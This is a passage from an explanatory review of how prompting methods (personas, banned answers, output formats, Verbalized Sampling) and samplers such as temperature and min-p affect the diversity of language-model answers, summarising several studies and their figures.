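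Schaeffer and colleagues then had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of sampled answers from the plain request, the poet persona and the anti-modal instruction. Among the answers it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% with the plain request to 34% with the poet persona and 35% with the anti-modal instruction. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance.

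These results sound contradictory, but effective rank doesn't count ideas. Each answer's embedding is a point, and the 750 answers form a cloud. A standard calculation finds the independent directions in which the cloud spreads, and the share $p_i$ of the total spread along each one. The effective rank is then

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

A cloud that spreads equally in 50 directions has an effective rank of 50.

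The effective rank can rise a lot without the answers varying in any new direction. Suppose one direction, perhaps the difference between rivers and everything else, accounts for 40% of the spread, and 100 other directions share the rest equally. The effective rank is 31. If the first direction's share falls to 10%, the effective rank rises to 87, although the answers still vary in the same 101 directions. More colourful vocabulary can also raise it. The average distance between two answers, a steadier measure, rose by only 30% with the poet persona, from 0.341 to 0.443.

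Counting ideas has the opposite weakness, because it misses rare ones. The labels covered 100 answers per topic and wording, and an idea counted only if at least ten answers shared it. No topic could have more than ten ideas, and a metaphor that appeared three times was labelled unclassifiable. The unclassifiable share rose from 20% with the plain request to around 40% with the two rewordings, while the most common idea's share fell by roughly as much, from 39% to about 20%. The additional unclassifiable answers may be fresh metaphors or muddled ones. The labels can't separate the two, and the researchers didn't measure quality.

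The rewordings did less to separate the models from each other. With the poet persona, each of the 15 models gave more varied answers, and the models' average positions spread in slightly more directions. But on 11 of the 12 topics the angles between those positions were no wider than before, so the models seem to give similar answers on average when they share this persona.

### The most common unusual answer

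A *conditional mode* is the most common answer to a reworded request. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ given request $x$, the mode is

$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x)$$

Adding a word to $x$ can change which answer is most likely, but the new distribution is not necessarily flatter than the old one.

An earlier round of *The One-Word Census* asked 44 models to "Name an unusual fruit." Durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, and the top three together made up 84%. The wording increased variety somewhat, as the models named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when asked for any fruit.

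How surprising durian is depends on which answers it is compared with. Among answers to the plain request, a fruit that no other model gave would score about 7.5 bits of surprisal. Among answers to the request for an *unusual* fruit, durian scores only 1.2 bits. So a person who asks once may well be pleased with the result. But if thirty pupils asked for an unusual fruit, using as wide a mix of models as the census did, their teacher could expect about 13 durians and 10 rambutans.

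Asking for boldness can make a set of ideas less varied. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, an AI agent took a random pool of 100 ideas and made each one bolder. This greatly reduced their diversity, which the researchers hadn't expected. One plausible reason is that a request for bolder ideas also has a most likely answer, so the agent added the same few bold features to different ideas.

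### Asking for novelty in general terms

For NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues tried a *system prompt*, an instruction that a developer places before the conversation. It described the model as "a producer of unique answers" who tries to give each user a new one. They sampled eight answers to each of 100 requests from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and compared them with one answer from each of eight people. The system prompt made the models' answers only marginally more varied, and so did paraphrasing the request each time.

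That instruction is nearly impossible to follow, because the model has no access to its answers in other conversations. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models gave answers roughly as varied as those of the eight people. That is a modest standard, since the eight were the paper's authors and worked at one institution. Still, their answers were noticeably more varied than a model's under plain sampling. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly in the mountains, the people offered names such as Oolong, Teazle and Greg. Of GPT-4o's five printed answers, three were Silver Mist or Silvermist, and the others were Luna Cascade and Luna Mist.

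A less predictable answer can also be a worse one. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore combined two scores. Originality $o$ is the fraction of an answer's *n-grams*, or runs of $n$ consecutive words, that don't occur in the model's training data. Quality $q$ is a rating by GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Novelty is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

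The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so gibberish and copies of excellent writing both score low. An answer with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets only 0.18.

A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model received 250 requests for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with odd household objects. One version of the prompt asked for novelty and explained what that meant. Another used *denial prompting*, which repeats the request over several rounds. After each round, GPT-4o picked out the main concepts in the answer, such as a theme or a literary device, and the next prompt banned them. Each cell in the table below gives quality, then the originality of six-word sequences.

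| Task | Base model | Post-trained model | Asked for novelty | Denial prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.77, 0.62 | 0.85, 0.68 | 0.78, 0.69 | 0.74, 0.73 |
| Poetry | 0.39, 0.57 | 0.62, 0.87 | 0.59, 0.90 | 0.59, 0.90 |
| Practical problems | 0.46, 0.75 | 0.62, 0.78 | 0.55, 0.77 | 0.56, 0.78 |

On stories and poetry, both prompts raised originality a little but lowered quality somewhat, and the combined novelty score rose slightly. On practical problems, quality fell, originality didn't improve, and the novelty score dropped. Padmakumar and colleagues attribute this to degenerate answers. Unusual answers to practical problems, such as a new use for a coat hanger, also have little value if they don't solve the problem.

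Post-training improved both scores on all three tasks, far more than either prompt did. This doesn't contradict the evidence that post-training makes answers more alike, because the study compared one answer per request with the training data, which measures novelty rather than diversity. The result also comes from only one pair of fairly old models.

### Personas

Newer models respond more strongly to some of these prompts. In December 2025, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for uses for a plastic bottle (*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 2026). They tried ten wordings of the request and ran each one 100 times per model. An automatic scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5.

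Three wordings raised the scores: "You are the most creative person on the planet", a prompt to think across domains such as art and survival, and an instruction to avoid generic ideas. Asking the model to think step by step or giving it an example answer didn't help. The "most creative person" prompt had a very large effect on Grok 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but little on Llama 3.3 70B. Wording accounted for 36% of the variation in originality and the choice of model for 41%, though the 36% would change with a different set of ten prompts.

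Haase and colleagues scored each idea separately, so these gains don't show that the ideas became more varied. If every model proposed the same unusual lamp, every lamp would score well. Longer ideas also tended to score higher, although the ranking of the models held up when the researchers corrected for length.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) use a better test of variety in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each, then sorted every idea by its field, the need it serves and the form of the product, which gives 810 possible combinations. Unlike comparing embeddings, sorting ideas this way doesn't confuse similar wording with similar content.

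| Source of ideas | Combinations covered |
|---|---|
| People | 208 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 |
| GPT-4o, 99 famous fitness entrepreneurs | 164 |
| GPT-4o, 99 ordinary personas | 208 |

The ordinary personas were picked at random from a large public collection and included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona works by making the model draw on a different part of its knowledge. On that view, it doesn't matter how creative the person is supposed to be, and famous entrepreneurs are a poor choice because texts often mention them together.

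The comparison slightly favors personas, however, because the model without one got the same prompt 99 times, while the others got 99 different prompts. Much of the variety therefore came from the set of personas rather than the model. Using one persona for everybody, such as Schaeffer's poet, lacks that advantage. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, the study of product ideas that tried a bolder agent, found that making personas and constraints more eccentric didn't steadily raise diversity.

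Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol and got the same main results, but GPT-5.6 Sol's ideas were even less varied than GPT-4o's. Its first ideas from ten sessions without a persona covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. Ten identical ideas would cover 3. Ordinary personas still beat famous ones overall on GPT-5.6 Sol, but by a smaller margin, and the two were about equal on first ideas.

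Within each session, a persona narrows the range of ideas because the model keeps returning to the persona's concerns. Deng and colleagues countered this by having the model draft a set of short titles, revise them to differ from one another, and then write out the ideas in full. Using this procedure with ordinary personas, GPT-4o produced more varied ideas than the people did.

### Banning the favourites

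Characters in stories by language models are very often called Elara or Elias. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, used this habit to compare remedies. They collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German, and measured repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random share a name:

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

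where $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$ and $N$ is the total number of characters.

Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Repetition rose in 13 of the 20 models, although the average increase was small enough to be due to chance. Turning on reasoning didn't help either. Giving each model a list of its own 20 most frequent names and telling it not to use them had a much larger effect.

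The table's first two columns of figures split the chance of a shared name into the part from each model's old favourites and the part from all other names. The last column gives the share of English names that appear in US records of real given names.

| Method | Old favourites | Other names | Real English names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the top 20 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
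| AI reviewer with a running count | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Candidate names checked against a running count | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

Mozo Quesada and colleagues compare the ban to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else. Gemma 3 switched to Hemlock, for example, and a version of Gemma trained to avoid overused phrases switched to Fitzwilliam. But by their own figures, the total chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, which contradicts their claim that the new names concentrate "just as heavily" as the old ones. The more serious problem is that many of the replacements were hardly names at all. The share of real names fell by more than half in English and Spanish, and from 43% to 9% in German.

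The ban backfired for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom named its characters until it received a list of forbidden names. It then called 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its repetition score nearly tripled. This may also be a problem for requests for something that has no name yet, since a model can overuse certain words even when it makes them up.

The two methods with a running count work better because they also catch replacement names, such as Hemlock, once those become common. The last method has the model propose five sets of names with probabilities, and a program outside the model picks a set whose names haven't come up too often. Its lead over the reviewer is doubtful because it produces many compound names, such as Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne, which count as different. On first names alone, the two methods are nearly equal, at about 1%.

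A short list of banned answers usually keeps those answers out, though there is some evidence that naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to use it. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a target word without using it or a set of forbidden words, as in the party game Taboo. When given the list in advance, the small model Gemma 3 4B complied 98.5% of the time, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied 92% of the time with reasoning and 83% without. With no list, the models happened to avoid the forbidden words in only about a quarter to a third of their descriptions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases in which a model used a word it had been told to avoid, and found that the instruction had raised that word's probability in 27% of them. That figure is a share of the failures only, and failures can be rare.

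### Asking for a format

Some requests make answers more conventional without mentioning originality. Software often prompts models to reply in JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeated 31 of the census requests with "Reply with JSON only" in place of the instruction to reply with one word.

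With JSON, the share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% when models had to pick any word, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Average surprisal across all 31 requests fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of them, so JSON mostly made answers that were already popular more common. The effect varied widely between models. Only six changed clearly when considered individually, all towards the conventional answer, and DeepSeek v3.2 lost half its score.

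The output format is part of the request, just as the word "unusual" is, and it can also change which answer is most likely. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as its colour in ordinary chat, but named it every time in JSON.

XML had nearly the same effect as JSON. The data formats YAML and CSV had no reliable effect overall, and asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly less conventional. Parikh thinks the main cause is training models to use software tools, where they mostly answer in JSON or XML. That can't be the whole explanation, because YAML raised the share of "serendipity" just as much as JSON did. Software that forces valid JSON doesn't explain the effect either, since adding it lowered surprisal by only another 0.03 bits.

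Small formatting rules may matter too. When Haase and colleagues told models not to use titles or colons in their ideas for the plastic bottle, the share of ideas that appeared only once fell by 5.9 percentage points. Part of that drop is probably just a matter of wording, since two models that both suggest a miniature greenhouse are more likely to phrase it identically without a title.

### What a user can expect

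Someone who wants one less obvious answer has a good chance of getting it. In the metaphor test, the poet persona roughly halved the chance of receiving the most common idea. Adjectives and general appeals for novelty are weaker and less reliable. If the obvious answers are known, it is better to list them as ones to avoid and check that the replacement is still good. People who need JSON could ask for the idea in ordinary prose and then have the model convert it, though Parikh didn't test that order.

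Getting an answer that other people won't also get is harder. Everyone who copies the same prompt draws from the same conditional distribution, so a prompt that becomes popular will produce its own predictable answers. The ordinary personas suggest that it could help to include something other people's requests don't contain, such as details of one's own job or town.

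## Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Asking a language model for one coffee joke in each of five separate conversations gives quite different results from asking once for five jokes. In a summary of their work on mode collapse, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all telling the same joke when asked for one about coffee, so a user who asks five times may well get that joke every time.

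In separate conversations, each answer depends only on the request. In a list, each answer also depends on the ones before it:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_i$ is answer number $i$. Suppose a model's most likely joke has a probability of 0.8. Five separate requests return that joke four times on average, and all five times in about a third of cases. A list will probably contain it only once, because the first joke is already in the text when the model writes the second, and lists of jokes seldom repeat a joke. "Tell me another" works in the same way, since the earlier jokes are still in the conversation.

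### The Verbalized Sampling prompt

*Verbalized Sampling*, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, adds a number to each item in the list. The prompt asks for several answers, usually five, and for the model's estimate of how probable each one is among all the answers it could give. It comes in several versions:

- In the step-by-step version, the model writes out some reasoning before it lists its answers.
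- In the multi-turn version, the user asks for five more answers with probabilities in the same conversation.
- Any version can include a limit, such as asking only for answers with a probability below 0.10.

Taken literally, the probability limit doesn't rule out any story, because any particular story is already far less probable than the limit. Models seem to treat it as a request for less common ideas. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the limit in steps from 1 to 0.001, the poems, stories and jokes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally became more varied. For questions with a limited set of right answers, a limit of around 0.1 worked best. Lower limits produced more wrong answers, and below 0.01 the models often returned nothing.

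### Why a distribution might have a different mode

Zhang and colleagues explain the method by imagining a model that has collapsed completely and always gives its single most likely reply. When the request is for one joke, that reply is the modal joke. When the request is for five jokes, it is a list, and picking from the list at random gives each joke a one in five chance. When the request is for jokes with probabilities, the reply is a set of jokes $y_i$ with weights $p_i$. A program can then draw from the set according to the weights:

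$$P(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \, \mathbf{1}[y = y_i]$$

The last symbol is 1 when $y$ is the $i$-th joke and 0 otherwise. With the right weights, this can reproduce the base model's distribution exactly, which an evenly weighted list can't do.

The proof shows only that such a reply *could* represent the base model's distribution. It assumes that the stated probabilities are right and that the list includes every possible answer, which is feasible for the 50 US states but not for jokes. Most of the experiments also don't use the stated probabilities to sample answers. In the creative tasks, all five answers count equally, so the theory can't fully explain the gains. In the abstract of their ICML version, Zhang and colleagues say more loosely that the prompt "relieves the pressure" to give one typical answer, but that would apply just as well to a prompt for an ordinary list.

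### The same number of answers from each method

A comparison is fairest when every method produces the same number of answers. For each creative task, Zhang and colleagues used 100 prompts and collected 30 answers per prompt with each method. The list method and Verbalized Sampling each produced five answers per call. The researchers tested nine models on poems and stories and ten on jokes, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They also asked eight models 40 factual questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as "Name a US state", and collected 100 answers per question.

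The table shows their published scores, averaged across models. Variety is the average embedding distance as a percentage, and quality is a score from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. VS stands for Verbalized Sampling.

| Measure | Single requests | Repeated turns | List | VS | VS, step by step | VS, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of poems | 11.4 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 | 23.2 |
| Variety of stories | 22.3 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 36.0 |
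| Variety of jokes | 30.0 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| Right answers covered | 10% | 51% | 64% | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| Quality of poems | 61.9 | 63.0 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 64.7 | 66.4 |
| Quality of stories | 59.7 | 60.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Quality of jokes | 84.0 | 84.2 | 83.9 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 81.7 |

Standard Verbalized Sampling produced stories 1.6 times as varied as those from single requests, poems 1.9 times as varied and jokes 2.1 times as varied. It did little harm to the quality of poems and jokes, but the quality score for stories fell by about three points.

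Human raters also found the answers more varied. They rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories, and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. The paper reports a 25.7% improvement in "human evaluation scores", which matches the increase for poems. The raters judged only how different the answers were, so this figure is not evidence that people found them better.

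On the Tulu 3 70B checkpoints, Verbalized Sampling kept the variety of poems at around 30% through every stage of post-training. After DPO, it retained 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for single requests. These percentages compare how spread out the poems were and don't measure how many of the base model's ideas had returned.

Zhang and colleagues also report that more capable models benefit more, with gains 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their scores support this only for poems. With the standard prompt, the smaller model in each pair gained slightly more on both stories and jokes. On poems, GPT-4.1 gained 4.6 points with that prompt and GPT-4.1 mini gained 6.4, so only the Gemini pair showed the reported trend.

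The method also did well on two practical tasks. In one, models played people whom another model tried to persuade to donate part of a $2 payment to charity. The measure was the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations, which can range from 0 (identical) to 1. The gap was 0.39 with single requests, 0.29 with lists and 0.20 with the better form of Verbalized Sampling. The method therefore made the simulated donors more realistic as a group, but the average error for individual donors hardly changed (0.65 and 0.63).

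In the other task, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics problems, and Zhang and colleagues trained small models on them. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. The average fell to 30.6% after training on problems from single requests. It rose to 34.3% with problems from lists, 36.1% with problems from standard Verbalized Sampling and 37.5% with problems from the multi-turn version.

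### Accuracy and safety

On 300 short factual questions, Verbalized Sampling did not reduce accuracy, but the extra variety added few correct answers. The models' top answer was right 31.0% of the time with single requests and 32.9% with Verbalized Sampling. At least one of five answers was right 43.0% of the time with single requests and 44.8% with Verbalized Sampling.

Zhang and colleagues also sent 353 harmful requests to six models. The models refused 98.2% of them when asked directly, 97.5% with standard Verbalized Sampling and 97.2% with a plain list. The difference between direct requests and Verbalized Sampling is about three requests per model, too few to suggest that the method bypasses safety training.

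### How much comes from the list

Asking for a plain list of answers already gives much of the improvement. The table shows the share of standard Verbalized Sampling's gain over single requests that a list also achieves.

| Task | By embedding distance | By human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | 66% | 35% |
| Stories | 59% | 6% |
| Jokes | 85% | 93% |

For the factual questions, asking for a list accounts for 95% of the gain in coverage. According to the human ratings, the probabilities contribute more for poems and stories, but these ratings cover only one model per task and 30 pairs of answers per method, and a single person rated most of the pairs. The benefit of adding probabilities also depends on the model. On poems, asking for a list did not increase GPT-4.1's variety, while Verbalized Sampling raised it from 10.6 to 15.2. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, the list was marginally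 better than Verbalized Sampling.

Even the part that the list doesn't explain may have little to do with probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions of the number, including some that give *unlikely* answers high scores, and none had a clear advantage. Perhaps asking for any such score serves as a cue that other answers exist. Asking for an irrelevant number beside each answer, such as its word count, could test this, but they don't report doing so. The two prompts also differ in format, since the list prompt asks for a Python list and the other for JSON.

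In a later study, *Gacha Decoding*, however, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that asking for a plain list often produced more variety than any other existing method they tried, including Verbalized Sampling. They tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.5, and counted variety only among answers that reached a quality threshold. They also compared these methods with a technique of their own. On Infinity-Chat queries with Opus 4.8, their technique needed about 55 answers to match the variety of 256 answers from lists, but only about 12 to match 256 from Verbalized Sampling.

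Geng and colleagues suggest that lists did better than in earlier work because they tuned the list length and collected up to 512 answers per prompt. The wording probably matters too, since their list prompt asked for "distinct and varied" answers, while Zhang and colleagues' prompt simply asked for five.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found lists effective. Asking for every answer in a single prompt gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. A carefully worded list prompt may therefore give most or all of the benefit without probabilities, though they may still help when the list prompt is weak.

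Other researchers have adopted the method, sometimes loosely. *Lost in the Request* (2026) uses what it calls verbalized sampling to reword emails, because single requests kept producing the same stock opening. Its prompt asks for six candidates, each with a different assigned framing, but doesn't ask for probabilities. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) uses the original method on open-ended questions and combines it with restoring some of a model's layers to their pretrained state. The combination gave more varied answers than the prompt alone in all three model families, so the prompt evidently doesn't recover all the variety available.

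### What the stated probabilities mean

When a model writes "0.05" beside a joke, the number could mean that the model would tell this joke in 5% of requests, or that 5% of people would tell it. If the question has a right answer, the number could also be the chance that the answer is correct. These quantities can be very different, and the evidence for the method is mainly about how common an answer is in human text.

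Zhang and colleagues asked models for every possible answer to "Name a US state", with probabilities, and averaged the results of ten trials. They compared the averages with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence from the RedPajama frequencies was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. A list that gives every state equal weight scores 0.44. Requests for a single state score above 14, because the models repeatedly return California and Texas and leave out most other states.

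So the models have a good idea of which states people write about most. But this doesn't show that they have access to their own pretraining probabilities, because a well-informed person could also guess that California comes up more often than Delaware. How often web pages mention a state also differs from how often people name it when asked for one. And the stated probabilities clearly differ from the model's actual probabilities when it is asked for a single state, because it then keeps saying California.

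Other work finds that models are better at describing a distribution of answers than at producing one through repeated replies. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to human data on nine behavioural tasks when they stated the distribution than when the benchmark built one from repeated replies. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) relies on a similar result by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that stated distributions did better than token probabilities or a sequence of simulated answers. When *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked for travel destinations, repeated requests for a single choice produced very few different ones, while one stated distribution covered about 35.

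The stated probabilities are a less reliable guide to what a model will do. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites a finding by Yamin and colleagues that these probabilities diverge from the choices models make. Geng and colleagues found a related problem when they had Opus 4.8 choose at random from its own list of options. Its choices clustered around the middle of the list, and variety was about half what an outside random number generator produced. A program is therefore a more reliable way to draw an answer according to its stated probability.

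*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review which found that a model's stated confidence that an answer is *correct* is less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. Most stated confidences fall between 80 and 100% and are multiples of five, according to research summarised in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). Asking for several guesses with probabilities improves calibration, though not on every task. With one small model, asking for a full distribution made calibration worse on olympiad mathematics problems.

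### Longer lists and repeated lists

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of poems per call from 1 to 20 and found that longer lists were more varied but lower in quality, whichever method they used. Geng and colleagues say that lists work well for short replies but not for long ones such as stories, and that the options eventually become redundant or poor.

Liu and colleagues measured variety and quality together on lists of 50 answers. They added up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divided by the total that 50 distinct, perfect answers would get. On requests from real users, the best single model of the 18 tested was the smallest OLMo 2, which has a billion parameters. It gave about 43 distinct answers per request but scored 23.8%. Had all 43 been perfect, it would have scored about 85%, so most of the shortfall came from low quality rather than repetition. Larger models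 did better on some requests, and choosing the best model for each request would have raised the score to 33.0%.

Several short lists avoid some of these problems, but separate calls can return much the same list. By the argument for Verbalized Sampling, a fully collapsed model would return an identical list every time. Real models don't collapse completely, but their lists differ because of random token choices, just as single answers do. Geng and colleagues found that list methods lost much of their variety when the sampler always took the most likely token. In Deng and colleagues' study of fitness ideas, GPT-4o's separate lists were much less varied than people's.

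Keeping the earlier lists in the conversation helps at least some models. On the factual questions, Claude 4 Sonnet covered 61% of the right answers with separate Verbalized Sampling calls and 80% with the multi-turn version. The average gain across models was much smaller, from 67% to 71%. Plain "give me another" turns are less dependable. Claude 4 Sonnet covered only 20% of the right answers with them, though it wasn't told that the next answer had to be different, which may partly explain the low coverage.

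### An illustration with a research question

Suppose a researcher wants to know why people in large cities walk faster than people in small towns. The prompt could ask for five distinct explanations and, for each, an estimate of the share of researchers who would name it first. That wording makes clear that the number measures how common an explanation is, not how likely it is to be true. The answers below are invented examples, not model output.

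| Explanation | Stated share |
|---|---|
| Wages are higher, so time is worth more | 0.40 |
| Crowds and noise make people hurry | 0.25 |
| City populations are younger | 0.15 |
| People match the pace of those around them | 0.12 |
| City residents cover longer distances on foot | 0.08 |

The researcher could then ask, in the same conversation, for five more explanations that fewer than 5% of researchers would name first and that work by a different mechanism from those already listed. The new explanations might be that people learn to hurry because pedestrian signals are short, that slow walkers take the bus and so aren't counted, or that observers in cities tend to measure speeds near offices. The last two would make the difference partly an artefact of who gets measured and where, and the first list had no explanations of this kind.

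The shares are a rough guide to which ideas are obvious, but a gap between 0.12 and 0.08 means very little. A low share doesn't show that an explanation is right. To test the suggestion about offices, the researcher could compare walking speeds on residential streets in both places.

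## Adding randomness and outside material

People who send a model the same request will get different ideas only if something differs between their conversations. The easiest difference to add is randomness, either in the choice of each token or before the answer begins. People can also add material the model wouldn't have come up with, such as their own notes.

### Raising the temperature

When a model writes a metaphor about time, a single token often determines whether it compares time to a river or to something else. A collapsed model puts nearly all the probability on one option for that token, but spreads it more widely for the surrounding words. Raising the temperature therefore changes the adjectives well before it replaces "river" with another image.

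Suppose that after "Time is a" a model gives "river" a probability of 0.979 and gives "thief" and "loaf" 0.01 each. It spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over 100,000 tokens that make no sense there. Raising the temperature has this effect:

| Temperature | "River" | "Thief" or "loaf" | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 93.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 63.9% | 6.0% | 30.1% |
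| 2 | 8.8% | 1.8% | 89.4% |

The sensible alternatives never get much above 6%. Flattening the distribution multiplies the smallest probabilities by the largest factors, and there are far more nonsensical tokens than good ones. The risk also grows with length: if every token carried the 2.1% risk in the second row, a 20-token sentence would have about a one in three chance of containing nonsense. Real probabilities vary more than this, but Janus's high-temperature tests of text-davinci-002 also ended in gibberish rather than new answers.

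Padmakumar and colleagues measured how temperature affects originality and quality by running the OLMo base model on their story, poetry and problem-solving tasks at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. Originality kept rising with temperature, but quality eventually fell fast enough to lower the combined novelty score. The best temperature differed between tasks, so they advise tuning it for each one. Any word sequence missing from the training data counts as original, even gibberish, so the rise in originality doesn't show that the model produced more ideas.

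Generating molecules is a cleaner test because a program can check whether each one is chemically valid. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), Llama 3 8B produced steadily more varied molecules as the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.5. The share that met the stated requirement stayed fairly steady at moderate temperatures, but both that share and the share that were valid fell noticeably at 1.25 and 1.5. So, at least on this task, a moderate increase in temperature can add variety with little loss of quality.

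Many users can't even make that adjustment. In *The One-Word Census*, 47 of the 105 model services ignored a requested temperature of 0. Parikh tested only 0, so some of these services might still apply a temperature of 1.5, but that isn't a safe assumption.

### Min-p and the dispute over it

If raising the temperature produces nonsense, a sampler could remove the unlikely tokens before drawing one. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Wu and Farnia found that it gave less varied text than plain sampling, but more varied text than greedy choice.

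*Min-p* sampling, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced, uses a cutoff that depends on the most likely token. It keeps a token $x$ only if

$$p(x) \ge m \cdot \max_{x'} p(x')$$

where $m$ is a setting such as 0.1. When the model is unsure, the cutoff is low and many tokens survive. When the model is confident, few do. The hope is that users can then raise the temperature without getting nonsense.

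In the metaphor example, an $m$ of 0.1 puts the cutoff at about 0.098, so only "river" remains, and changing the temperature afterwards can't restore the other words. If the sampler applies a temperature of 2 before the cutoff, "thief" and "loaf" just pass it, the nonsense is still removed, and the probability of "river" falls to 83%. So min-p can help in principle, but it removes the most when one word is much more probable than the rest, which is where mode collapse occurs.

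In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tried min-p with $m$ at 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Fewer pairs of responses had a similarity above 0.9, but 81% were still above 0.7 and 61.2% above 0.8. They took this as evidence that mode collapse persists even with a sampler designed for diversity. Their main runs used top-p at 0.9, which would also have removed everything but the river in the example, so those runs weren't the "maximally aggressive sampling" that the paper calls them.

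In their 2026 critique, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p's failure could be evidence about other methods only if min-p normally increased diversity, and that nobody had shown that it did.

Their reply relies on an earlier reanalysis, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), of the human ratings that the inventors of min-p had collected. The original analysis had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. The reanalysis included them and compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures, which made 12 tests. Five tests favoured min-p at the usual threshold for significance. After a correction for the number of tests, only one did, for quality at a temperature of 3. More participants said they preferred plain sampling than said they preferred min-p.

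Min-p's inventors ran a second study with a different rubric and longer stories, this time applying the temperature before the cutoff. Min-p did better than the other samplers only at settings where its quality and diversity scores were below those it got at other settings, so someone looking for the best text would have had no reason to choose min-p.

The ratings support Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that min-p hasn't been shown to increase diversity. They don't rule out a small benefit, since the first study had 53 participants and could easily have missed one. Newer samplers continue the same approach. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports up to 25.6% higher accuracy than samplers such as top-p and min-p, but accuracy at high temperatures reflects how well a sampler keeps text coherent, not whether it finds other ideas.

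### Putting the randomness before the answer

Chance can also enter through the prompt, as a random word or string $z$ that changes with every call. Across many calls, the probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose there are four possible strings, and each makes a different metaphor 90% likely. Each response is as predictable as before to anyone who knows its string, but no metaphor appears in much more than a quarter of all responses. If all four strings make the river metaphor the most likely, adding them doesn't increase the variety of metaphors. The method works only if the added text changes which *idea* the model is most likely to produce.

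*Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) calls $z$ a diversity source and sorts methods by what $z$ contains. Some methods, such as Verbalized Sampling, have no $z$. In others, $z$ is a string with no meaning for the task, or it steers the content of the answer.

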